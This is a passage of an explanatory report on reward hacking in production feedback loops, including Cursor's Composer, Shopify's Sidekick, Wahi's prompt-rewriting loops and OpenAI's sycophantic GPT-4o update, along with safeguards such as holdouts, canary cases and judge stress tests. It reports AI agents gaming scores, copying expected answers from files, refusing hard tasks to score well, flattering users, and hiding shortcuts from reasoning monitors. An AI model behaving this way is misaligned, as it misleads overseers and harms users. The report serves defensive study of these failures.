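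Having the agent review its own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the score, cut failures on chip programs by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on the algorithms, and in some settings it made things worse.

Part of the error may come from how an agent interprets its task. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's willingness to game a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success would earn points. Describing the grader in an agent's instructions could therefore change the behaviour the grader is meant to measure.

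### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a scorer can read it to catch shortcuts that don't show in the final answer. But penalising shortcuts found in the reasoning can make a model less likely to mention the ones it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

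*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often the reasoning contained words connected with hacking. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement while the model's behaviour was getting worse. If the 26% also applies to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from 11 to 46.

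A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or, often more easily, by no longer mentioning them. In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the scorer, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore probably why the model in the other run stopped mentioning them. Both runs were small experiments, and neither was used for a production model.

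An earlier OpenAI experiment had a similar result. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), penalising one model's reasoning in training reduced its cheating but did not end it, and the model stopped mentioning cheating in its reasoning. A team would then lose a useful way to detect cheating. In the same research, a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

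The shop has good reason to let a judge read the refund agent's reasoning when it is only monitoring, because somebody should know if the agent writes that it is skipping the eligibility check. But if the shop uses that judge's score to choose between versions, it will favour versions that skip the check without saying so in their reasoning. Choosing among twenty sets of instructions pushes the agent in the same direction as training would, though far less strongly. It is safer to score what the agent did and keep its reasoning out of any score that decides how the agent changes.

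Even without such a penalty, a record of reasoning that shows no misbehaviour is weak evidence that there was none. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which questions contained hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

### When optimisation does help

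No realistic score is completely safe to optimise. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) gives a formal definition from earlier work, in which a proxy is "unhackable" if raising it can never lower true quality. Very few pairs of proxy and true measure meet this condition. Optimisation still helps in many cases, depending on how accurate the proxy is, how strong the search is and how many fresh human labels are available.

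In the selection calculation, the winner's advantage over the average version is proportional to the correlation between score and quality. When scoring errors and quality have equal spreads, the correlation is 0.71, and the best of 100 versions is 1.8 units better than average. If the errors had half the spread of quality, the correlation would be 0.89 and the winner would be 2.2 units better. If they had three times the spread, it would be only 0.8 units better. Shihab and colleagues also found, in games and simulated control tasks, that the match between the reward and the true aim significantly affected how often systems exploited the reward. But as the experiment with reasoning judges shows, the score has to remain accurate on the answers that the search produces.

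A weak search gets much of the benefit with less risk. In the first table, trying ten versions raises quality by 1.1 units. Trying another 990 adds only 1.2 more and gives the search many more chances to find a large scoring error. The shop is therefore better off comparing a few versions that differ for good reasons than hundreds of random variations.

How far a search can usefully go depends on the number of human labels behind the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the real gain is roughly proportional to

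√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons used to train the proxy and K is how far the search may move the model from its starting point, measured as KL divergence. They proved this for a simplified model and then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the human labellers and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the results closely. Once K exceeds ln M, more searching brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. More labels raise the limit, but slowly: going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M and raises the possible gain by only about 41%. These were comparisons between single answers, so the formula doesn't tell the shop how many versions of an agent it can safely try.

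The timing of the labels also matters, because optimisation changes the agent's replies. If people label some of the new replies and the team updates the scorer before continuing, the scorer is again accurate on the kind of replies the agent now produces. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues' formula for the gain is d(α − β ln d). They estimated that splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k.

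With invented values of 3 for α and 1 for β, optimising over a distance of 20 in one round leaves a gain of about 0.1, because over-optimisation cancels nearly all of the improvement. Four rounds of 5 give a gain of about 28. The real benefit is surely smaller, since this estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Fresh labels also don't remove the ordinary noise that makes a winner look better than it is.

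The shop gets 50 labelled runs a week, and a program that tries hundreds of versions overnight will finish before any of the next 50 arrive. To benefit from fresh labels, the shop would have to pause the program after each round, have people label replies from the leading version, and check the judge against those labels before starting the next round.

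## What went wrong in production feedback loops

Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours, rather than waiting for people to label replies. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how this works and describes two shortcuts that the agent learned. Shopify, Wahi and OpenAI have published similar accounts. Apart from some newspaper reporting on OpenAI, all of this evidence comes from the people who ran the loops and chose which failures to publish, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

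### Cursor's coding agent

Each round starts with the version of Composer that customers are using. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions and turns their reactions into rewards. It then uses these to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases it and the next round begins.

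Cursor keeps the rounds short so that the training data come from the model it is training, or a nearly identical version. According to Jackson and colleagues, older data would make training harder and over-optimisation more likely. Short rounds are possible because most users react to an edit within an hour.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in a set format. Cursor originally discarded any run with an invalid call. Composer then began to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score.

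Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. An honest attempt earns −0.6 points on average. A broken tool call earns 0 because Cursor discards the run. Composer therefore scores better with a broken call than with an honest attempt on any task where its chance of success is below 50%. Training makes failed attempts less likely but doesn't discourage broken calls, so they make up a growing share of runs. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

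The other shortcut was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became worse than editing. Without intervention, the share of replies with an edit would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable.

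Cursor also measured its gains in an A/B test. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

If the first figure is a share of the edits made, it could rise because Composer avoids difficult edits. Suppose users keep 90% of 60 easy edits and 50% of 40 risky ones, or 74 out of 100 edits. If Composer asks a question in place of half the risky edits, users keep 64 out of 80. The share kept rises from 74% to 80%, but users get ten fewer useful edits. Cursor's gains may well be real, but they would be more convincing if reported with the editing rate.

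### Shopify's Sidekick

In 2025 Shopify trained a model for Sidekick using what it calls gated rewards. Ordinary code checks that an answer has valid syntax and uses the shop's data fields correctly, and judges score whether it does what the merchant asked. The training method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same request.

The model learned several ways to score well without doing the work. On difficult tasks, it explained why it couldn't help instead of trying. This may be because answers were compared within a group. If seven answers to a hard request contain errors and the eighth is a well-written refusal, the refusal may get the highest score. The model also invented identifiers and filled fields with values they don't allow.

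One shortcut involved customer tags, which are labels that merchants attach to customers. When asked for all customers with the status "enabled", the model filtered for customers whose tags contain the word "enabled" instead of checking their account status. The query is valid, so it passes a syntax check, and a judge that reads it quickly might accept it because it contains the right word. The merchant gets a list of customers tagged "enabled", which is probably empty.

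Shopify updated both the code checks and the judges to recognise these tricks. Syntax validation accuracy rose from about 93% to about 99%, and the judges' average correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.75. A judge can evidently be good enough to measure an agent but too weak to train one against. The original judges' correlation of 0.66 gives a square of 0.44, which is above the 0.4 that Arawjo recommends for a judge that helps to estimate a pass rate.

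After the repairs, and despite the extra work with gates and judges, the new method only matched Shopify's earlier one, supervised fine-tuning, on the quality of whole conversations. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good examples. Shopify presents the result as a success, and it was probably an improvement on the model that had learned the tricks.

### Shopify's daily loop

By 2026 Shopify was retraining one of Sidekick's agents every day. This agent answers merchants' questions, such as which products are almost out of stock, by writing and running queries on the shop's data. Shopify describes the loop as follows:

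1. A judge scores live conversations and picks out the bad ones.
2. Several large models criticise each failure, and another model merges their criticisms into one instruction.
3. The system inserts this instruction before the merchant's message and replays the conversation from there.
4. The judge scores the replay. If it passes, it becomes training material. If it fails again, Toloka's annotators correct it by hand.
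5. A smaller model learns to imitate the repaired conversations, then goes through GRPO with the judge's scores as the reward.

Shopify now tests a judge more thoroughly before training against it. It checks whether the judge would have picked the winners of past A/B tests. It also makes one behaviour worse on purpose and checks that the matching score falls. For example, if the agent stops trying to do what the merchant wants, the score for fulfilling the merchant's goal should drop. This directly tests whether the judge catches the kind of refusal that caused trouble in 2025.

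Shopify reports that the small model now gives better answers than the large general-purpose models, and estimates that it costs about $1 million a year to run instead of $27 million. The saving is easy to believe, but the gain in quality is harder to assess because Shopify gives no figure for it that is independent of the judge.

The judge in this loop selects the failures, approves the repairs and sets the rewards. If it misses an error, the conversation never enters the repair process, where annotators see only conversations that have failed twice. The kettle refund would not have reached them. The random conversations that people label to calibrate the judge are probably Shopify's best chance of finding such errors.

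### Wahi's prompt-rewriting loops

Wahi's loops rewrite the instructions of an agent or a judge, without changing the model's weights, and keep each new version if its score on a fixed set of cases doesn't drop. He ran them in production, but the scores came from test suites, not live traffic. He doesn't report that any of the faulty instructions below reached users. The suites had 9 to 100 cases, most had fewer than 20, and each result comes from a single run.

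In an early prototype of a loop for improving a code-quality judge, the rewriting model replaced all of the judge's criteria with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge returned prose without any ratings. The program that collected the ratings found none and silently entered a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. The average distance from the human scores then fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop selected the version with no criteria.

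Always giving a score of 3 can produce a lower average error than a real judge because 3 is in the middle of the scale. If people give four packages 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 4, the judge is off by 1.25 points on average, while a constant 3 is off by 0.5. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the error, although his paper also lists it among the changes that automatic checks rejected.

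The opposite error also occurred when one rewrite made an agent return its findings as a list, but the scoring program expected a different structure. The findings were correct, but the program crashed on them. Depending on how the software handled the crash, either the whole run stopped, or the agent scored 0% and the loop discarded a good change.

In the compliance work, one judge compared the agent's explanation with a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The feedback loop rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not improve.

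The exact figures need some caution. The compliance suites had at most 19 cases. In a suite that small, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% can only be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. So unless Wahi pooled several suites, he must have scored a different number of cases before and after. The rise is large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion.

In early benchmark runs, the agents could open files, and their working folders still held the results of previous tests. Agents found the expected answers to their current cases in these files and copied them. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." These runs scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases. When Wahi cleared the folder and removed the agents' tools, the score fell to 68.1%, or 32 cases. Scores on five other suites also fell from 100%, to between 35.3% and 88.9%.

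The clean runs also removed tools that the agents had legitimate uses for, which may explain some of the difference. In one suite, four cases timed out because the instructions required the agent to read a reference file it could no longer open.

Wahi discovered the copying by luck. One of the 47 cases had a mistaken expected answer, which reported an ordinary full stop as a fatal breach of the rules. No honest agent would give that answer, but the cheating runs did. A feedback loop that relied on the 100% score would have had no failures left to work on, and it would have treated any change that stopped the copying as a regression.

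One feedback loop made its agent worse because a label was wrong. A program converted contract reviewers' comments into compliance labels, either "violation" or "no violation". If a certain piece of text was missing from the record, the program entered "no violation", even if the reviewer had plainly described a violation. It gave that label to an agreement that lacked legally required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as an error. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but left it unable to do that part of the job.

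This label and the default 3 are the same kind of mistake, because software filled in a missing value with a plausible one. Either would have produced one wrong number in a one-off test, but in a loop they determined which instructions were kept.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. "Sycophancy" is the usual term for this tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

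OpenAI trains such models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the main reward gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the honest reply 6 and the flattering one 10. If ratings make up 25% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.25. If another change raises their share to 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.5 to 7. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although neither change would have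 done so alone.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report. They write that people in the test were more likely to come back to this version every day. Return rate had become an important measure at the company.

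OpenAI also had staff who talked to each new model and judged how it behaved, and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because users' reactions were positive.

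OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users complained straight away, and one got the chatbot to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

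Rolling back the update only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept this version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the one before it. OpenAI didn't introduce a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though it doesn't tie them specifically to the withdrawn update, and some of the warning signs date from March.

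### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk when a model trains on live use, but is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is no check outside the benchmark. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to do. If the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition, and each attempted hack reveals a flaw that developers can fix.

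The argument depends heavily on that "if". The users in OpenAI's A/B test were real, and their reactions were part of the problem because they preferred the flattering model and came back to it more often. A team relying on those figures would have concluded, as OpenAI did, that the update was a clear improvement.

But users also exposed the problem within two days of the release, through complaints that the ratings and return visits had not predicted. One reason may be the number of people involved. If one user in 100,000 complains publicly about flattery, a test on 10,000 people will probably produce no complaints, while ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would produce about 5,000. The late March version, which also flattered people but less blatantly, was in use for about a month before the update and again afterwards.

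Cursor's example of the clarifying questions doesn't fit the argument well either. Users presumably found needless questions annoying, but their reactions did not correct the reward. Cursor's staff caught the problem by monitoring how often the agent made edits.

A second case at Shopify better supports Cursor's view. Shopify trained a model to build automated workflows for merchants, and it matched the system it was meant to replace on every offline measure. But when Shopify gave the new model 1% of live traffic, it saw immediately that merchants switched on 35% fewer of the model's workflows. The 300 test cases had left out much of what merchants ask for, such as changes to existing workflows. Shopify closed the gap in two weeks.

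Even so, Shopify decided to optimise for a judge that agrees with experts rather than for the activation rate, the share of workflows that merchants switch on. It considered the activation rate too noisy, since that also depends on what merchants need, but it still checks that the rate doesn't fall.

Programmers can probably catch bad work more easily than most users, because code often fails visibly. Keeping an edit is a stronger sign of approval than clicking a thumbs-up button. According to ZenML's summary of a discussion among Cursor's team, the team sees thumbs ratings as problematic, partly because only some users give them, and has considered signals such as whether code stays in place and whether customers leave. But a programmer can keep code for months without noticing a security hole in it.

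Some shortcuts are almost impossible for users to see because the answers look plausible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) discusses one that appeared in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". According to an OpenAI text quoted by Jayjader, a forum user, a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This still occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4. The paper shows that an automatic audit could have found the behaviour before release by having the new model answer real requests from earlier conversations.

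When users do notice something odd, the cause can still take months to find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI found that it used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. The company found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when it compared training answers with and without these words. A reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", but the habit had also spread to replies without it. By then OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too.

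On this evidence, Cursor is right about shortcuts that harm users in ways they quickly notice. Its argument fails when users enjoy the shortcut, can't see it, or when it harms someone else instead. The invented shop would have the last problem if it trained its refund agent on thumbs-up ratings. The agent would learn to pay refunds that customers weren't due, and very few customers would complain.

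### Patterns and their symptoms

The people who ran the loops saw some of the symptoms below. The others are predictions based on how each shortcut works.

| Pattern | Where it occurred | Symptom to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent produces runs that nobody scores | Composer's broken tool calls | More discarded or unscored runs, especially on hard tasks |
| The agent avoids risky work | Composer's questions, Sidekick's refusals | The score rises while the share of tasks attempted falls |
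| The output is valid but doesn't do what the user asked | Sidekick's customer tags | One catch-all option becomes much more common, or queries return nothing |
| Software fills in a missing score | Wahi's gutted judge | Many identical scores, along with errors in reading the judge's output |
| The agent imitates the judge's language | Wahi's compliance explanations | One score jumps while related scores stay flat, and replies start to open alike |
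| The agent can reach the answers | Wahi's contract benchmark | Perfect scores, even on cases with a wrong expected answer |
| A wrong label punishes correct work | Wahi's tax rules | The loop deletes a rule that an expert would keep |
| The agent pleases the person who rates it | GPT-4o | Ratings and return visits rise while careful reviewers have doubts |

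## Safeguards when scores drive changes to agents

In several of these cases, a higher score was enough to put a new version in place. A safer loop treats a higher score as a reason to test the version further. The shop could release changes to its refund agent in this order:

1. State the aim, the limits that the new version may not breach, and the rule for keeping or withdrawing it.
2. Propose a change, such as new instructions, a new tool description or a different model.
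3. Run programmatic gates, which reject the change if it breaks a fixed rule.
4. Test the new version on a holdout, a set of cases that whoever proposed the change has never seen.
5. Have people review a random sample of its replies, mixed with replies from the old version and without any scores.
6. Release it to a small share of customers.
7. Compare outcomes between customers who got the old version and those who got the new one.
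8. Keep or withdraw the new version under the rule from step 1.

For step 1, *From traces to experiments* (Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva), a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, recommends stating the change, the conversations it concerns, the main measure and the limits on other measures. The shop might write: "In refund conversations with more than three messages, restating the customer's request before acting will raise the resolution rate from 70% to at least 80%. The policy pass rate must stay above 98%, and costs may rise by at most 10%." With the target written down, nobody can later call a rise to only 74% a success.

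Microsoft's November 2026 guide to closed-loop evaluation in Foundry sets similar limits. A version meant to improve quality must also preserve scores in existing categories, pass every critical safety and business check, and stay within limits on cost and response time. A version meant to save money must meet a quality floor and score within an allowed margin of the current version. The floor is essential because each promoted version becomes the baseline for the next. With a one-point margin, quality could fall ten points over ten rounds even if every round stayed within the margin.

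Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* likewise describes promoting a change only if quality holds in every area. This rule needs some tolerance for noise. If the shop scores ten types of request separately and the new version is equally good at all of them, at least one score will almost certainly drop by chance.

Foundry automates the search for a better version, but the customer still has to supply much of the protection: the test copy of its tools, the reviewed labels, the script that applies the release policy, and the routing that sends some sessions to the new version. The optimizer is still in preview, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026).

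The version released to customers must also be the one that passed the tests. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* advises companies to pin the version in use before creating a new one, then test and approve the exact version they will release. If an engineer changes even one line after the tests, the results no longer apply. Jarmak also warns that a review can record a rejection without stopping the release. The shop can check for this by submitting a deliberately bad version and seeing whether it is released.

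### Separating the roles

A program that proposes a change, judges it and applies it can approve its own mistakes. After the failures in his loops, Wahi divided the work among four components:

- A critic reads failed training cases and explains what went wrong, but may not write new instructions.
- An optimizer turns the explanation into a small edit, but can't run tests or apply the edit.
- A "teacher" reviews the text of the edit, but can't change it.
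- An orchestrator runs the tests and applies edits that have passed the checks. It is the only component with access to files and tools.

This stops the optimizer from reading the expected answers or changing the scorer, but it doesn't help when the components share a weakness. All of Wahi's components run on one family of models, and the teacher reads text written to persuade it. The optimizer also gets up to three attempts and retains the teacher's earlier objections. An edit that passes on the third attempt may be better, or the optimizer may have learned what this teacher accepts.

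The shop can separate the roles without any of this software. The engineer who writes the refund agent's new instructions shouldn't also label the replies.

### Code checks and limits on each round

Before the teacher sees an edit, Wahi's software applies four rules. The edit may add at most one example and change at most two instructions. It may not include instructions to open files, search or run commands. The edited instructions must still load correctly and specify the same output format. The software rejects any edit that breaks a rule, regardless of the teacher's assessment.

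The format rule adds almost no overhead and would catch the edit that made an agent return a list its scorer couldn't read. But such rules catch only the problems their author thought of. The ban on commands, for example, matches known phrases, so an edit that words a command differently can pass.

Limiting the size of each edit makes its effect easier to identify and slows memorisation. The most direct way to overfit is to copy a test case into the instructions as an example, so Wahi requires examples to be invented, anonymous and built around a stated principle. The teacher also rejects edits that copy about ten or more consecutive words from a training case.

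Even at two edits a round, an agent can accumulate 100 edits in 50 rounds, and Wahi's loop keeps any edit that doesn't lower the training score, including edits with no measurable effect. The shop should therefore compare each new version with both the previous round's version and the last one that people reviewed carefully.

A strict limit on edits can also leave contradictions in the instructions. When four of Wahi's cases timed out over the missing reference file, adding an exception below the original instruction fixed only two of them. All four passed once the exception came before that instruction and explicitly took priority over it. Wahi raises the limit to five edits when the critic finds that the instructions need restructuring.

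### Holdouts

A holdout catches changes that work only on the cases used to develop them. Wahi tuned a code-quality judge on 15 directories until it matched the reference scores on 80% of them. On all 54 directories, it matched on only 51.9%. If it still matched on 12 of the original 15, it matched on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of this gap may be due to the reference scores for those 39, which a model had produced.

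For his agents, Wahi splits each suite into a training part and a holdout with the same share of passes and failures, and never changes the split. The orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on the holdout, so failure details can't reach the optimizer. If the training score rises and the holdout score doesn't, the software warns but doesn't reject the edit. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no holdout, and seven of his ten suites are that small.

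A holdout becomes less reliable the more often it is used to choose between versions. If the shop tests twenty versions on it and releases the best, it has selected partly for luck on those cases. Microsoft's workflow gives the optimizer its own training and validation data and keeps a separate suite for the release decision. The shop could do the same and replace some of the release cases every few months.

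The holdout also has to contain the right cases. Virani and colleagues recommend scoring two sets separately, one that mirrors normal traffic and one with extra hard cases. Datadog built a test set of 100 queries for an agent that improves database queries, and 30 of them needed no improvement. The shop's holdout similarly needs refund requests that the agent should refuse, because otherwise an agent that paid every request would score very well.

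A holdout can't catch a version that gets undeserved high scores from the judge if the same judge scores both sets. The stock passage that raised Wahi's compliance scores would probably have raised them on new cases too.

### Canary cases

A canary case is a test that an agent can't pass without cheating if the scorer works. The shop could add a refund request to its test suite whose expected answer is a $61.83 refund on a $20 order. An agent that follows the policy will fail this case every time. If a version passes, it has probably seen the expected answers, or the scorer is passing everything.

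Wahi now plants one faulty case in each suite, and a perfect score triggers an audit before anybody trusts the result. He got the idea from the faulty contract case that exposed his cheating agents. The method works even if nobody knows how the agent got the answers, but it misses an agent that copies only some of them, and it can't detect a biased judge.

The shop should keep canary cases out of the failures it gives to the optimizer. Otherwise the optimizer will try to fix a case that always fails and may damage good instructions, just as the wrong label in Wahi's compliance data led his loop to delete the tax rules.

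### Releasing to a few customers first

Companies also use "canary" for a release to a small share of traffic. Microsoft's *Implement progressive deployment strategies* suggests sending 5% of requests to the new version and watching its quality for 24 hours. If the scores stay steady, the share rises to 25%, 50% and then 100% over several days. If they drop by more than a set amount, the system automatically restores the old version.

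This schedule suits a large service. With 1,000 refund conversations a week, 5% of a day's traffic is about seven conversations. If the new version failed 20% of the time instead of 10%, all seven would still have a 21% chance of succeeding. The small release limits the damage and reveals crashes, but it includes too few conversations to measure quality.

The shop needs an experiment to measure quality. If it splits refund conversations equally, each version gets 500 a week. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 680 scored conversations for each version, or roughly ten days. Virani and colleagues recommend keeping each customer on the same version throughout and running the test to a stopping point fixed in advance. Stopping as soon as the new version is ahead would favour versions that lead by chance.

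Datadog sells a service called Online Experiments that lets teams compare versions of an agent on real traffic instead of relying only on fixed test sets, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026). Datadog's documentation lists cost, token use, custom evaluation scores and product analytics events among the possible measures.

If the shop compares the versions using the judge that guided the search, a version that exploits the judge's errors will win again. The shop therefore needs a second measure that is never used in the loop, such as repeated complaints.

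This measure is slow. If 4% of refund conversations normally lead to a complaint within 14 days, detecting a rise to 6% takes about 1,860 conversations for each version. The shop would need nearly four weeks to collect them and two more weeks for the last complaints to arrive. The measure would also miss errors that customers like, such as the kettle refund. And if the shop uses complaints to choose between many versions, the complaint rate becomes another target, so the shop should use it only for the few versions that reach this stage.

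Virani and colleagues also suggest checking scorers against the results of past experiments, as Shopify does with its judges. If the shop's judge picked the eventual winner in only five of ten experiments, it did no better than chance.

### Wahi's record

In about 50 rounds across ten suites, Wahi's safeguards recorded 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate dropped after the edit, so the loop reversed it | 6 |
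| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the judge's criteria with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed a canary case by copying the answer | 1 |

The six reversals are the best evidence that the procedure is useful. Each edit had passed the code checks and the teacher had approved it, yet the agent got worse. One suite's pass rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading a change evidently isn't enough to predict its effect, which is a reason for the shop to review replies as well as instructions.

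The total of 13 overstates what the finished system caught. Both edits with too many examples occurred because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the code allowed one. The placeholder and the copied answer appear to be the early incidents that led Wahi to build some of these safeguards.

The evidence that the improvements were real is also thin. On Wahi's largest suite, one run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 holdout cases. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. But the holdout gain is only two cases, and repeating the test with nothing changed could move the result by one case. The agent probably improved, but two cases are too few to show by how much. The safeguards rejected nothing in that run.

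Wahi didn't run the same loop without the safeguards, so the record doesn't show how much they helped. He leaves the comparison with a control optimizer to a companion paper. He also marks three of his eleven types of failure as open, including judges that rank a cosmetic fault above a serious one and judges that reject a correct explanation because of its wording.

### Tracking the gap between scores and human ratings

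None of these safeguards reliably shows when a given judge score no longer reflects the same quality as before. People have to keep rating the agent's replies to detect that. For example, the shop could label 200 random runs of the refund agent at three points during a search and have the judge score the same runs.

| Version | Judge's pass rate | Human pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
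| After 5 rounds | 85% | 82% | 3 points |
| After 10 rounds | 90% | 79% | 11 points |

During the first five rounds, the judge's score and the human ratings rose together. During the next five, the judge's score rose by another five points while human-rated quality fell by three, a decline that would not appear on a dashboard showing only the judge's score.

The fall from 82% to 79% could be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about eight points with 200 labels each time. The growing gap between the judge and the reviewers is better evidence, because both rated the same runs. The gap grew by nine points, and the margin of error on that change is about seven points if they disagreed on 12% of runs at the start and 15% at the end.

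The shop should decide before the search begins when it will stop. It should stop if the judge's score has risen since the last check and human-rated quality has not, or if the gap between the two has grown by more than its margin of error. It then returns to the last version that passed this test, which here is the one after five rounds. The shop can't be sure that this version is better than the newest one, but it has no evidence that the extra rounds helped.

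This rule will sometimes stop a useful search. If quality really improves by two points between checks, 200 labels will fail to show any gain about 30% of the time. When no gain shows, the shop can label more runs before deciding. Wahi's loop instead stops when the training score hasn't improved for three rounds in a row, so it would have kept going in the example above, where the score was still rising.

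The labels must come from the current version's runs. If the shop rescored the first 200 runs with the same judge after every round, the gap would stay at about two points, because neither the runs nor the judge had changed. Rescoring old runs can detect a change in the judge, but not whether the agent has learned to exploit the judge. The sample must also be random and include runs that the judge passed, because it may have passed some of them by mistake.

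### Detecting judge exploitation with rewritten answers

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, presented at the ACL 2026 conference, propose a way to detect some of these exploits. A program rewrites an answer five times, changing only its format, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. It then makes five other versions that change the content and keep the format. The judge scores them all, and the program calculates:

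format share = drop from format changes / (drop from format changes + drop from content changes)

If changing the format lowers the score by 3 points and changing the content lowers it by 1, the format share is 0.75. That is above the researchers' limit of 0.6, so the program flags the answer.

The complete detector combines this stress test with two other checks. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and the other looks for correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. The researchers trained Llama 3 models against fixed judges and had people label 1,200 examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, 74.2% of the detector's alarms were right (precision), and it found 78.6% of the exploits (recall). With a Llama judge, the figures were 71.8% and 75.3%.

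If 171 of 1,000 answers exploited the judge, about the rate in the study, the detector would find 134 of them and raise 47 false alarms. These counts may be slightly optimistic, because the paper's headline figures match its results for summarising text, the task with the best results of the four. Another table in the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for all 1,200 examples.

The researchers also saw the judge become less reliable during training. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to 0.61 at the tenth. Across the experiments, the warning typically came three checkpoints before people noticed quality decline.

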